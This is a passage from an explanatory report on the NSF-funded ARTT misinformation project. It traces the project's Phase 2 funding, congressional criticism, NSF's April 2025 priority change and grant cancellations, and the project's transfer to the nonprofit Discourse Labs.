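An agency may prepare for hostile coverage without having anything to hide, and after the attacks of December 2022 NSF had good reason to expect more. The list of outlets is harder to excuse, because a public body that answers some journalists and shuns others for their politics would be controlling the news about itself. NSF deserves credit for not taking the idea further.

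Jordan also complained that NSF was withholding records from Congress, and the subcommittee subpoenaed the agency hours after the report came out. He told NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, that the agency "has not produced the highest priority documents", according to the Washington Examiner article *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). The dispute was over internal records, and an agency can be slow to hand those over while being open about whom it funds. The staff therefore reached their conclusion about NSF's motives before seeing the documents that Jordan considered most important.

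The charge of concealment is weak in ARTT's case. Hacks/Hackers named NSF as the source of the $5 million when it announced the Phase 2 award. The announcement quoted Michael Pozmantier, NSF's programme director for Track F, who called the project's focus on discussing difficult topics "incredibly important". He is unlikely to have supplied a statement for the press release if he wanted to hide NSF's role in ARTT.

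NSF also published information about the project. Its award sheet, *NSF’s Convergence Accelerator’s 2022 Cohort Phase 2 Award* (2022), names Hacks/Hackers and the three project leaders and gives an email address for questions. The Phase 1 sheet also gives Pozmantier's address. Fox News quoted from an NSF video on YouTube that introduced the project to the public.

Some gaps in the record slightly support the staff's suspicion. Neither NSF nor Hacks/Hackers immediately answered Fox's questions in December 2022, and NSF's award sheets alone did not show what ARTT cost.

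## What happened to ARTT's funding afterwards?

ARTT's federal funding appears to have ended on schedule in 2024, some months before NSF stopped supporting research on combating misinformation. A representative of Discourse Labs, the small nonprofit that took over the project, told The Federalist that NSF had funded ARTT "from 2021 to 2024". The House report had urged Congress to cut off the funding, but there is no sign that the report shortened ARTT's contract.

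### When the contract ended

NSF's award sheets give a start date for the contract but no end date. Hacks/Hackers announced the two-year Phase 2 award in October 2022, which suggests that it ended in autumn 2024. The statement from Discourse Labs supports only the year and is equally consistent with a short extension within 2024. A federal spending record for the contract would confirm the end date by listing each sum NSF committed and any change of date, but none has been found.

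Tax filings make an early cut-off of funding unlikely. American nonprofits report their income each year on Form 990. ProPublica's *Hacks Hackers*, which compiles these returns, shows the organisation's revenue rising from $1.40 million in 2022 to $3.64 million in 2023, the first full year of Phase 2. Grantable's *Hacks Hackers*, a similar profile for fundraisers, shows it falling to $2.04 million in 2024, the year of the House report.

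Despite that drop, Hacks/Hackers passed on about $1.05 million to others in both years. In 2024 it paid about $841,000 to five of ARTT's partners, including $723,688 to the University of Washington and smaller sums to the Philadelphia hospital and the Social Science Research Council. If Hacks/Hackers had lost its NSF contract, its largest, in February, it would probably not have kept paying its partners at the previous year's rate.

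Hacks/Hackers described the purpose of every payment only as furthering its mission, so the link to ARTT is inferred from who received the money. It also spent about $600,000 more than it took in during 2024, so some of the payments may have come from NSF money received the year before. Still, the payments suggest that ARTT passed the progress review required for a second year of Phase 2 funding.

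Whether NSF paid the full $5 million is less clear. Hacks/Hackers received $5.68 million from all sources in 2023 and 2024 combined. If its other income stayed at the 2020 level of $739,000 a year, about $4.2 million of that total was additional income, most of it presumably for ARTT. But 2020 may have been an unusually poor year. Using 2019 revenue of $1.45 million instead lowers the estimate to about $2.8 million. NSF may also have paid some of the award in late 2022 or after 2024.

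### NSF's policy of April 2025

On 18 April 2025 NSF published a new statement of priorities, which now appears on its page *Updates on priorities* (2025). According to the passage on speech, which NASA Watch's *Rethinking the Science Priorities at NSF* (2025) reproduces, NSF would no longer support research "with the goal of combating" misinformation, disinformation or malinformation (true information spread to do harm) that could be used to infringe Americans' speech rights in a way that "advances a preferred narrative about significant matters of public debate".

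The reasoning is close to that of the House staff. A project could lose support if somebody could use its results to restrict speech, even if the project itself restricted nobody's. ARTT promoted a view but restricted nobody else's, so it would have been a borderline case, and a strict reader of the policy might have let it through. But an official searching for key words would have found "Vaccine Hesitancy and Misinformation" in the project's original title, and might well have withdrawn support on that basis alone.

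NSF had defended ARTT to Senator Ernst only two years earlier, and Panchanathan was still its director when the agency changed its mind.

The cancellations started at once. The first wave covered around 430 grants worth about $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, which was based partly on a leaked spreadsheet. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, gave lower figures of 402 grants and $233 million in savings. Misinformation research was only a small part of either total. Nearly two dozen of the cancelled projects dealt with disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled physical systems or cybersecurity scholarships. Many of the others aimed to widen access to science education.

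ARTT does not appear to have been among the cancelled projects, but its absence from lists of cancelled grants would prove little because ARTT held a contract. Coon and Hagen (2025) told University of Minnesota researchers in *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities* that NSF ended the grants under a clause in its general conditions for awards. NSF's stated reason was that the work no longer "effectuated" its priorities. The American Institute of Physics (2025) noted in *The Week of April 21, 2025* that the Trump administration had been using this wording as a legal mechanism for ending grants. To end a contract, NSF would have used federal purchasing rules instead. The public list of terminated grants is also out of date, since as of May 2026 NSF had not updated it since June 2025, according to Ross (2026) in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*.

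The dates are better evidence, because if NSF's funding of ARTT ended in 2024, there was nothing left to cancel in April 2025. The later court cases have little bearing on ARTT for the same reason. In *Thakur v. Trump*, a court ordered the government to restore some grants to University of California researchers. Such an order helps a team whose award still has time and money left.

### Did the House report play a part?

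There is no evidence that the House report affected ARTT's finances. The staff criticised CourseCorrect, the Wisconsin dashboard, in much more detail, as one of the four projects they profiled. In April 2025, fourteen months after the report, a university spokesman told The Federalist that NSF was still funding CourseCorrect. This suggests that the report did not affect ARTT's funding, since CourseCorrect would have been a more obvious choice if NSF had been quietly dropping projects to appease the committee.

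An NSF spokesman also told The Federalist that the programme had made no awards since 2021 and would make none in future. This was not much of a concession, because the programme's topics changed every year and Track F would have had only one group of teams even if nobody had objected to it. The spokesman's date is questionable, since the Phase 2 awards came in 2022, but he may have been counting those as continuations of the 2021 awards.

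The policy of April 2025 had more immediate causes than the House report. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF begins terminating select grant funding* (2025) attributes the cuts to misinformation research to an executive action President Trump took that January. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation's *‘Misinformation’ Researchers Are Losing It After Trump Admin Cuts More Funding* identifies it as "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship", an order from his first day in office. DOGE officials arrived at NSF on 14 April, four days before the new priorities came out. Several people told Nextgov/FCW that DOGE was driving the cancellations, although one was relying partly on rumour and the timing.

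The House report may have had an indirect influence by giving critics of Track F a detailed case to work from. In February 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked NSF for records about the track. The first three items in its request concerned communications with the University of Michigan, Meedan and the University of Wisconsin, the institutions behind three of the four projects the House staff had profiled. Two weeks later the conservative Media Research Center attacked the programme in *Initiative #5* (MRC Free Speech America, 2025), part of a report on 57 alleged censorship initiatives of the Biden administration.

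So people were still making the argument shortly before NSF changed its policy. That is weak evidence that the argument caused the change, because the executive order was already in force and neither group had any authority over NSF. A draft of the order that cited the House report, or an email in which an NSF official relied on the report, would be better evidence, but no such document seems to have been made public.

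### From Hacks/Hackers to Discourse Labs

In April 2025 the website Reclaim The Net, which campaigns against online censorship, claimed that ARTT and similar projects were still active under new names. The claim was based on a 2 April article in The Federalist, which supports it for only some of the projects. CourseCorrect had become Chime In, and Expert Voices Together had moved to an organisation called Right To Be. But WiseDex was inactive, Co-Insights had concluded in 2024, and a project called TrustFinder had never got beyond its planning year.

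ARTT kept its name and moved to Discourse Labs, a new organisation founded in 2024 whose leaders came directly from the project. The conference profile *Connie Moon Sehat, PhD*, from JDC Events, lists Sehat as co-founder and director of research. Roesner and Zhang are vice-presidents of the board. The other two board members, Heather Santana and Mark Coatney, had both worked for Hacks/Hackers, which paid each of them the same in 2024 as in 2023. Discourse Labs paid no salaries in 2024, so the staff probably moved around the end of that year, which is consistent with a contract that ran for its full term.

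Discourse Labs' only income in 2024 was a grant of about $100,200 from its parent, Hacks/Hackers, according to Impala's *Discourse Labs Inc*, a profile of the new nonprofit for grantmakers. Discourse Labs spent less than $5,000 that year and carried the rest into 2025.

Discourse Labs was a much smaller operation than ARTT had been, according to its 2025 tax return, which the website Siviq has published. It spent $312,119, mostly on pay for four employees. That was about an eighth of what the Phase 2 award would have provided in an average year. Sehat, whom Hacks/Hackers had employed full-time, worked 20 hours a week for $60,450. The organisation's income was $237,692, and it covered the difference from its savings. By the end of the year it had $20,969 in cash, less than a month's spending at the 2025 rate.

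The Federalist complained in April 2025 that Discourse Labs had posted no tax documents showing new sources of money. The tax return that Sehat signed in February 2026 reports $236,284 in contributions, none of them government grants, but the public version omits the donors' names.

Some federal money may still have reached Discourse Labs indirectly. Almost a quarter of its 2025 spending came from savings, which were what remained of the Hacks/Hackers grant. Hacks/Hackers also had other income, and neither organisation's return shows whether the grant was paid from the NSF contract. If it was, up to about $95,000 of that federal money was still helping to pay for the work a year after the contract ended.

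ARTT is unlikely to receive NSF funding again while the 2025 policy stands. Ross also reported in May 2026 that new science grants had become scarce.

### What is left of ARTT

Discourse Labs reported mostly teaching and publishing in 2025. In spring it introduced a new version of its ARTT curriculum for public health communicators, and a class at Texas A&M University–San Antonio was the first to use it. It also worked with the National Public Health Information Coalition, one of ARTT's partners, on guidelines for using AI in health messages. A working group spent a year on the guidelines, according to *AI helpful, but must be used cautiously* (McGill, 2025). Their checklist for communicators includes confirming that citations in AI-written text are accurate, because AI tools sometimes invent them. Under the guidelines, the person who sends a message remains responsible for it.

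In June 2025 Discourse Labs launched two "discourse maps", online diagrams of the reasoning and evidence for a claim. One claim is that vaccines are safe and help to keep communities healthy, and the other is that scientific knowledge is reliable. Discourse Labs then shared the maps in Reddit conversations for the rest of the year. The Guide had helped other people to write replies, but now the organisation was openly advocating a view itself, which is harder to describe as neutral. Private charities ordinarily do this, however, and the objection that the government was paying for persuasion is much weaker when the charity reports no government grants.

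The status of the Guide is less clear. CoLab's *Discourse Labs*, an undated page from a cooperative of software developers, states that CoLab "built and supports" ARTT. The present-tense "supports" suggests that some version of the software outlived the NSF contract. But Discourse Labs did not mention the Guide among its main achievements for 2025, and it recorded only $11,723 for research and development outside salaries. That would not buy much new software, though Discourse Labs could have kept an existing website running for far less.

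It is therefore unconfirmed whether the public release planned for August 2024 took place and whether the Guide still accepts users in 2026. A librarian who wanted to try the Guide would have to ask Discourse Labs.
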